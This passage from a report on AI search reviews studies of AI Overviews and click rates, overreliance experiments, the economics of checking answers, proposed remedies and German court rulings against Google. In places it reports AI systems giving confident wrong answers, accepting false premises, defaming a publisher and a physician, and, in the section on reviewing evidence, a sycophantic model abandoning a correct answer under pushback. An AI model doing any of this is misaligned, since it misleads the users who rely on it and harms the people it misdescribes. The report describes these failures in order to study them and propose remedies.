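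These figures don't show that Overviews caused people to click less, because Google may show Overviews mostly for questions that people can settle without opening a page. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits, but they could not account for other factors, such as how simple the answer was. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

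Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, have causal evidence, because they decided at random who would see Overviews. In January and February 2026, just over 1,000 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group it left Google unchanged. For another it removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. (A third group got Google's AI Mode, but many of its members dropped out.)

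Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension had hidden it. That is 38% fewer clicks, or 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's later revised results. People clicked no outside links in 72% of these searches when they saw the Overview and 54% when it was hidden. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the Overviews caused the difference.

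Removing Overviews made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with Google, how good they thought its information was or how easily they found it. More than 95% of people in each group either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. This suggests that Overviews added little to the experience of searching, but the researchers did not test whether they affected what people learned.

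Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking, even when the Overview caused the drop. Someone who sees no Overview may click a link just to find out how long to boil an egg. With an Overview, they already have an answer, so the same click would be a check. The extra clicks from people whose Overviews were hidden can't have been checks of an AI answer, because they had none to check. People can also check without clicking, by reading the excerpts lower on the page or by searching again.

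Pew's 1% figure is more direct evidence, because opening a cited page is the obvious way to check whether it supports the answer. The researchers counted only the first three links in each Overview, but those were the most prominent. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside Overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. People who clicked through to a website stayed about as long whether or not they could see Overviews, so there is no sign that the remaining clicks were unusually careful checks.

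### What happens when the answer is wrong

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested whether people end up making worse decisions, which clicks can't show. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* reports two experiments they ran at Microsoft Research in spring 2023. They released an early version of the paper that year as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*.

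In the first experiment, 90 people in the United States were asked to imagine running a delivery service in a city. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs. The better one had more cargo space with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some used a search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

The first four tasks compared popular car models that GPT-3.5 handled well. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made the SUV with the most cargo space look like the one with the least.

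| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The AI tool halved the time people took without significantly changing their accuracy on the first four tasks. On the fifth, all 51 people using the tool chose a vehicle that matched what it had told them. The 27 who received wrong information chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who received correct information chose the right one.

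Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked for it again, although it was oddly small for a large SUV. Most people who got a wrong answer to a single query had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. Getting the right answer was therefore largely a matter of lucky wording rather than greater care. Afterward, people who had used the AI tool rated its results about as reliable as people who had used the search engine rated theirs.

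This is a clear example of overreliance, but the fall from 93% to 47% is not a general estimate of the harm from AI search. It comes from one question, which the researchers chose because the model usually got it wrong. With so few participants, the true figure for the AI group could plausibly be from 34% to 61%. GPT-3.5 had no web search and gave no links, whereas a current assistant would probably find the right figure on a car site and cite it.

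The second experiment tested whether people would look again if the tool showed its uncertainty. The researchers gave 120 people three similar tasks, and GPT-3 was likely to make a mistake on the last one. One group saw plain text. A second group saw each measurement marked in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red marks.

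On the last task, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colors and 53% of those who saw only red. The improvement came mostly from people who noticed a red number and searched again. Among people whose first query asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 in the two color groups asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 in the plain-text group.

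This result would be hard to match with a real assistant. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so a second query would usually fix the error. The red marks also matched errors more closely than a model's own probabilities usually do. Even under these conditions, more than 40% of people who saw the colors chose the wrong vehicle.

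No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment with a current assistant. Other experiments have compared chatbots with search engines, and their results suggest that checking less does little harm when the chatbot is usually right. *The Decision to Verify* describes one in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but did no worse at choosing the best of several options. In another experiment, on medical questions, people with an AI system checked other sources less and answered less accurately than people without one.

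### Who checks, and which answers?

People could check rarely and still catch most errors if they mainly checked the wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether they do. When an AI system did not show its uncertainty, people did not check its wrong answers significantly more often than its right ones. When it showed how uncertain it was about the answer as a whole, they reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. That helps, but they still reported no search for about half of the wrong answers.

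*The Decision to Verify* suggests that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were correct. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

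Some participants checked everything, while others never saw a reason to doubt the chatbot. Their existing trust in chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than the properties of the answers were. Overreliance therefore persisted even though participants could easily search the web. Some participants relied on the chatbot too little because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for it.

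The chatbot's manner also mattered. About half of the participants used a chatbot with a warm conversational style, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other participants agreed with a neutral chatbot's wrong answers. Style can therefore mislead people even when the facts in an answer stay the same. Citations can have a similar effect, since they raise trust even when they are invalid.

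Knowledge of chatbots helped. Participants who understood them better answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong.

Checking didn't always lead to the right answer. Participants who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This is a correlation, and people who compare AI systems may differ in other ways. The paper also cites five experiments in which searching online to evaluate a false or misleading news story made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. Searching for the words of a false story can turn up more copies of it.

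### Warnings and time pressure

Many assistants display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In another, information about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they had read.

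Blanchard and colleagues explain such results by separating three things that researchers often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the mistake. A general warning affects only doubt, and Kelley and colleagues found that most people already know AI makes mistakes. Their respondents disliked being reminded of this but responded well to instructions to double-check.

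Most of the experiments in the review measured only whether people relied on the answer. If a warning has no effect, these experiments can't show whether people ignored it, took it seriously but didn't check, or checked badly.

There is less evidence on time pressure. Kelley and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers and other professionals said a lack of time limited how critically they could think about AI output. That is plausible, but people may also blame a lack of time for checks they would have skipped anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants a deadline and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepts.

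### When is it reasonable not to check?

Users can't realistically check every claim in an AI answer. An AI Overview contains about 13 factual claims on average, according to Xu and colleagues. At three minutes per claim, checking them all would take about 39 minutes, far longer than an ordinary search. A sensible user would check only the claims they plan to act on, and only when the expected benefit is worth the time.

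The expected benefit depends on three quantities:

- p, the probability that the answer is wrong
- d, the probability that a check would reveal the error in time
- L, the loss from acting on the wrong answer

If c is the cost of the check, checking is worthwhile when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes three minutes and the user values their time at $20 an hour, so the cost of checking, c, is $1. If 10% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, the break-even loss is $1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80), or $12.50. If a mistake would cost more than that, the user should check.

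The table shows the expected benefit of a $1 check in three invented cases. The last column assumes a better assistant that is wrong 2% of the time.

| Consequence of a wrong answer | Loss | Benefit if 10% are wrong | Benefit if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a bet about a film's release date | $5 | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Driving to a shop that is closed | $30 | $2.40 | $0.48 |
| Buying a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong day | $200 | $16.00 | $3.20 |

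It makes sense to check the shop's hours and the event's date with the weaker assistant, but only the ticket with the better one. For medical or legal questions, a check can be worthwhile even when errors are very rare. If 1% of answers are wrong and a mistake would cost $10,000, the same check has an expected benefit of $80.

The loss also depends on who is held responsible for the mistake. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing made-up citations, treating this as a failure to check rather than an excusable error by the tool. By contrast, when Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Few people who act on a wrong AI Overview can expect compensation.

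The formula leaves out the risk that a check will lead the user to reject a right answer. If that happened to 2% of right answers, and each rejection caused the same loss as accepting a wrong answer, the break-even point in the first example would rise from $12.50 to about $16. A faster check would lower it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about as well from a few retrieved passages as from the full document, and did so faster.

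The calculation also suggests caution about the experiments, because participants had little financial reason to check. Spatharioti and colleagues paid a flat fee, and *The Decision to Verify* paid £0.10 per question answered, so wrong answers didn't cost participants any money. People choosing a real car might be more careful. The search-engine group in the SUV experiment had no more to gain and still got 93% right on the last task, but they had to look through search results to get any answer.

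A larger difficulty is that users don't know p, the probability that the answer in front of them is wrong. They can use the average error rate for the subject as a rough substitute. In the October 2026 audit of answers about voting logistics, 13.9% contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. At that rate, if checking an official election website costs $1 in time, it is worthwhile for anyone who would pay more than about $9 to avoid missing the vote. Checking only the answers that look suspicious would miss most of the wrong ones.

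As assistants improve, it becomes reasonable to check them less, which can cancel out the gain in accuracy. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and its user checks every answer and corrects 80% of the errors, 2% of the answers the user relies on will still be wrong. If a better assistant is wrong 2% of the time and the user never checks it, the user saves a lot of time but is misled just as often.

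## What would help users notice errors?

A remedy can make answers easier to check, make a check more likely to find the error, or show users which answers most need checking. It can also stop a wrong answer from appearing. Each remedy works against only some kinds of error. For example, users who open a cited page can see whether it supports the claim, but this doesn't show them whether the page itself is wrong.

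### Opening the source, then looking beyond it

The simplest check is to open the link beside a claim and search the page for the name, date or figure. This would have exposed the error in the Google result that reversed the infection risks of abortion. Reading a few sentences on either side also helps, because a qualifier the assistant left out is often there, like the one missing from ChatGPT's claim about extreme weather events.

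Aral and colleagues propose a "two-click rule" for decisions about health, money, law or civic matters, under which users open at least two primary sources behind the answer. They want schools, hospitals and courts to make this a policy. They haven't tested the rule. Its weakness is that the assistant chose both pages, so if both repeat the same false story, a reader who follows the rule will become more confident in it. Opening one cited page and finding another without the assistant's help takes a little longer, but it guards against false, outdated and one-sided sources.

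Two pages are independent only if their authors learned the fact separately. Ten news sites that copied one press release count as one source. To check whether Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals had won an award, a reader would need the organizer's own list of winners, not a business directory that had copied the company's website.

It also helps to search for the underlying event, because searching for the claim's own words can turn up more copies of a false story.

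### Asking neutrally

How users word a question matters for the same reason. An assistant is more likely to mention addiction when asked "What does nicotine do to the body?" than when asked about "beneficial effects of nicotine". On a disputed subject, a user can ask for the case on each side and compare the answers.

Neutral wording also protects against false premises, which chatbots often accepted in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues. Instead of asking for the Heritage Foundation's figure for progress on Project 2025, a user could ask who has counted the policies and what they found, which gives the assistant no false detail to accept. Rewording takes a few seconds, but people can leave out an assumption only if they notice they are making it.

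AI search may make errors harder to notice. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked for and read a narrower range of views with a language model than with ordinary search. When the model had an opinionated tone, it tended to reinforce what they already believed.

### Asking the assistant to review its evidence

Mike Caulfield, who developed a widely taught method for checking online claims, advises users to ask the assistant to review its evidence. A user might write, "What is the evidence for and against this, and which page does each point come from?" This can prompt a new search and reveal conflicts that the first answer left out. Asking "Are you sure?" is riskier, because a sycophantic model may change a correct answer in response.

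A review might have worked in a case before a court in Aachen, Germany, in which Google's AI Mode had confused two professors. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode") (Pfitzer, 2026), the court concluded that Google would have learned the statements were false if it had put the wronged professor's objections to its own AI. This is a court's inference about one case, not an experimental result. The professor also knew exactly what was wrong, whereas most users don't. If the assistant finds the same false page again, its review will confirm the error.

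### Why a second assistant gives weak confirmation

Users can quickly check an answer by asking another assistant, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each assistant is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is at most 1 ÷ 82, or about 1.2%.

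Suppose two assistants each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and half of each one's errors come from false pages that both of them find, so they give the same wrong answer to 5% of questions. They are both right about 85.3% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 5 ÷ 90.3, or about 5.5%. Checking with a second assistant has roughly halved the risk of error from 10%, but the user might have expected the risk to nearly disappear.

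Two assistants are likely to share some errors, since they search the same web and companies train models on much of the same text. Asking a second assistant is better for exposing guesses, because two models that don't know a birthday will probably pick different dates. A user who gets different answers therefore has good reason to look further, though matching answers aren't enough reason to stop checking.

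### Linking each claim to a passage

Aral and colleagues want every nontrivial claim in an AI answer to link to the specific passage that supports it. Google's links are less specific. According to LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich, an icon beside part of an AI Overview opens a box of search results that may be relevant as references or as further reading. Readers can't tell which a given link is. In the case before the court, the first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company.

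Links to exact passages would make checking faster. But in Li and Aral's experiment, even invalid references raised trust, so adding links could make a company's answers more persuasive without making them more reliable.

A product could reduce this problem by printing the cited passage beside the claim, so that readers could see a mismatch without clicking. This may help more than a better link, because people rarely open cited pages. Aral and colleagues hope that links for individual claims will send publishers more visitors, but printing the passage might reduce visits, since readers who have already seen it have less reason to open the page.

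### Showing confidence

General warnings seem to do little. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, people highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample product messages. They preferred advice to check answers, but the exercise did not test whether that advice helped them catch errors.

Showing how confident the assistant is in particular claims could direct users' attention better, as the red marks did in the SUV experiment. Showing uncertainty about the whole answer helped less in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where people reported searching the internet after 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones.

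If an assistant gave 900 right and 100 wrong answers, users searching at those rates would check 411 answers, 51 of them wrong. A random 411 answers would include about 41 wrong ones. The display would therefore lead users to check only about ten more wrong answers than they would by choosing at random, and some of their searches would not reveal the mistake.

Li and Aral also found that confidence highlighting made people trust the information less, whether the displayed confidence was high or low. People may have treated the highlighting as a general warning rather than a guide to which claims were doubtful. A model can also assign high confidence to a false claim, so even users who interpret the display correctly will miss some errors.

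### Marking disagreement and declining to answer

Aral and colleagues also propose badges for claims on which reputable sources disagree. They cite the SUV experiment as evidence for both the badges and confidence highlighting, but the experiment tested only the highlighting.

Badges might work because they would be fairly rare. The cited pages disagreed about only 1.4% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked, so fewer than one Overview in five would need a badge. The answer about the Bob Marley Museum's opening year would need one.

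The hard part is deciding which sources count as reputable. If any dissenting page could trigger a badge, chemtrails would be labeled "contested," creating the false balance that the badge was meant to prevent. If the standard is too strict, the badge won't appear in some cases of real disagreement. The badge also can't show a conflict with a page that the search never found.

An assistant can decline to answer when the evidence is too thin. Penalizing wrong answers in testing would encourage this, and developers can also add a check before the answer appears. Kalai and colleagues tried one such check on difficult trivia, asking GPT-5 each question twice. It removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile unless losing a right answer is more than about four times as bad as receiving a wrong one.

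When an assistant can't answer a question, it is more useful if it explains why. A user who reads "I found no page that gives this date" learns that searching again may not help, while one who reads "I found two dates and can't tell which is right" learns what to look for. Google's message that an AI Overview is unavailable doesn't include a reason.

### What an automatic checker catches

A company could also run an automatic claim checker, like the one Xu and colleagues used to compare AI Overviews with their cited pages. The program could delete or rewrite unsupported claims before anyone saw them, or mark them for the reader.

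Marking them all might not work well, because that audit found at least one in more than half of Overviews, and readers who saw so many warnings might soon ignore them. Deleting them avoids that problem but can remove true statements, perhaps including the claim that Coachella tickets were on sale at AXS.

A checker that relies on the cited pages also can't detect a false source. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, with these invented numbers:

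| Claim | Supported by a cited page | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| True | 900 | 40 |
| False | 30 | 30 |

A checker that perfectly detects whether the cited page supports a claim flags 70 of the 1,000 claims, and 30 of those 70 are false. Another 30 false claims are among the 930 that pass, so the error rate falls from 6% to about 3%. But if the product marks every passing claim "verified", those 30 false claims will be marked too. A label such as "matches the cited page" would be more accurate, though readers might still take it to mean "true".

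The claims on the Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals website would pass for this reason. To catch them, a checker would need to search for independent evidence, such as records of the company's executives, and treat finding none as a warning. This takes more computing power and time, and it would cast doubt on some genuine small companies that few people have written about.

### Audits and access to data

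Independent audits can help users without requiring them to check anything. The October 2026 audit found that Claude made far more errors about voting than ChatGPT, so a voter who knew this could have lowered their risk of getting a wrong answer by switching assistants. Audits can also prompt companies to fix faults, though perhaps only for the queries that failed, as may have happened with Bing after NPR's test.

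Outside auditors still don't know what most people ask or which answers they receive. Aral and colleagues want companies to publish quarterly figures for each country and topic, including how many searches get an AI answer, how often people open the cited pages and how many errors internal tests find. They also want governments to require standardized, audited reports that include the rate of unsupported claims and the number of complaints.

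If companies reported their error rates, the very wide range of estimates of how many wrong answers Google gives each day would narrow. But the companies would need a common definition of an error, or each could choose the definition that gave it the lowest rate.

Researchers also need access to AI search products to test remedies. Aral and colleagues call for "safe-harbor" access, which would let researchers audit a product even if its terms of use restrict measurement. They want experiments that randomly give some people claim-level links or badges and measure whether those people open sources and make better decisions. Researchers might do some of this without a company's help, using a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's to add passages or warnings to Overviews instead of hiding them. But only the companies have records of billions of searches, and releasing those would require strong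 privacy protection.

### The German rulings

Courts can hold a company responsible for a wrong answer even if no user notices the error. In January 2026, an AI Overview confused a Munich publisher with other companies and wrongly linked it to scams. Google's autocomplete suggested the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam) after the name of the publisher's online shop, and users who accepted it could get an Overview that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It included the accusation that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions, along with advice on how to respond.

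The publisher's lawyers complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar Overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

*A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect liability for this kind of harm, and that courts have long applied the indirect kind to search engines. A search engine has to act on an unlawful page only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover AI Overviews, because they summarize other people's pages and the links make this clear.

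LG München I rejected that argument on May 28, 2026, and held Google directly liable. It treated the Overview as Google's own statement because Google's AI had evaluated the search results and presented them in its own words and structure. Above all, the Overview contained claims that were on none of the linked pages, so the publisher could not have sued those websites over them.

The court also explained why the lenient rule for search engines did not apply. That rule exists because people need search engines to use the internet, and because a search engine can't readily verify what strangers have published. The court reasoned that people can manage without AI Overviews, and that Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting anyone. In effect, the court expected Google to be able to do what a claim checker does.

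At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can check the links and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement doesn't become lawful just because readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the Overview to a front-page headline that readers can understand without opening the newspaper. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

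The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It ruled for Google on two others because the publisher had not shown that one, about working with a debt collector, was false, and the Overview had never made the other. By then Google was showing different Overviews, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk that the system would generate the old claims again.

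The professor in the Aachen case was a physician who had recently left a university hospital. Pfitzer reports that AI Mode attributed another man's suspension, criminal conviction and employment lawsuits to the professor. The professor wrote to Google the day he learned of this, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter. On September 24, 2026, the regional court prohibited the three versions of the text that he had challenged. The court relied on the Munich reasoning and also on Google's knowledge of the error.

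Neither ruling settles the law. Both are interim orders from courts of first instance, and a court can accept a sworn statement as sufficient evidence for such an order. Higher courts may disagree, though Pfitzer's article does not mention an appeal in either case. The Munich court also considered whether a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it didn't need to decide because the publisher had complained. The physician had also complained.

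In the Munich case, the linked pages did not connect the publisher with the other companies. Google's public statement that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web therefore poorly describes what happened (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

It better fits LG Berlin II (2026), a case about AI answers on "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that resemble famous brands. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, the court found on June 1 that Google had not used the brand's trademarks in its own advertising. The answers largely matched the ordinary results below them, and every statement in the Overview had a link. This ruling doesn't contradict the one from Munich, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and the Munich case was about reputation. But both courts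 gave weight to how closely an answer followed its sources.

Liability works best for false statements about people or companies, who have a reason to notice them and the knowledge to disprove them. Nobody is likely to sue over a museum's wrong opening year or a one-sided list of nicotine's effects. Anyone who does sue needs a record of the answer because, as the Berlin court observed, Google generates each answer anew and may not repeat it. Pfitzer recommends a screenshot with the search terms, date and time.

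Misleading medical wording is also difficult to challenge. In 2025, surgeons sued over a Google AI Overview about penis lengthening, arguing that it wrongly implied they cut through erectile tissue. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that a Frankfurt court rejected their claim but accepted that Google can be liable for false information.

Liability may also suppress true information. The Munich court required Google to provide evidence for most of the damaging factual claims, and ruled that reviews by unknown customers were not enough. A cautious company might therefore withhold warnings about real scams when the only evidence is customers' complaints.

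### Which remedy works against which error?

Researchers have tested few of these remedies directly on current assistants, so most of the ratings below are judgments based on how each remedy works.

| Remedy | Hallucination | Biased selection | Outdated knowledge | False source | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cited passage | Strong | Weak | Partial | None | Time for each claim |
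| Find an independent source | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | More time |
| Ask neutrally, or ask both sides | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | A few seconds |
| Ask for a review of the evidence | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | May talk the model out of a right answer |
| Ask a second assistant | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | False reassurance |
| Show the passage beside each claim | Strong | Weak | Partial | None | Fewer visits to publishers |
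| Show confidence | Partial | None | Weak | None | Less trust in right answers |
| Mark disagreement | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Possible false balance |
| Abstain | Strong | None | Partial | Weak | Fewer right answers |
| Check claims against cited pages | Strong | None | Partial | None | Computing, and loss of some true claims |
| Audits and data access | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Public funding and privacy safeguards |
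| Liability | Strong for claims about people or companies | Weak | Partial | Partial | Some true warnings withheld |
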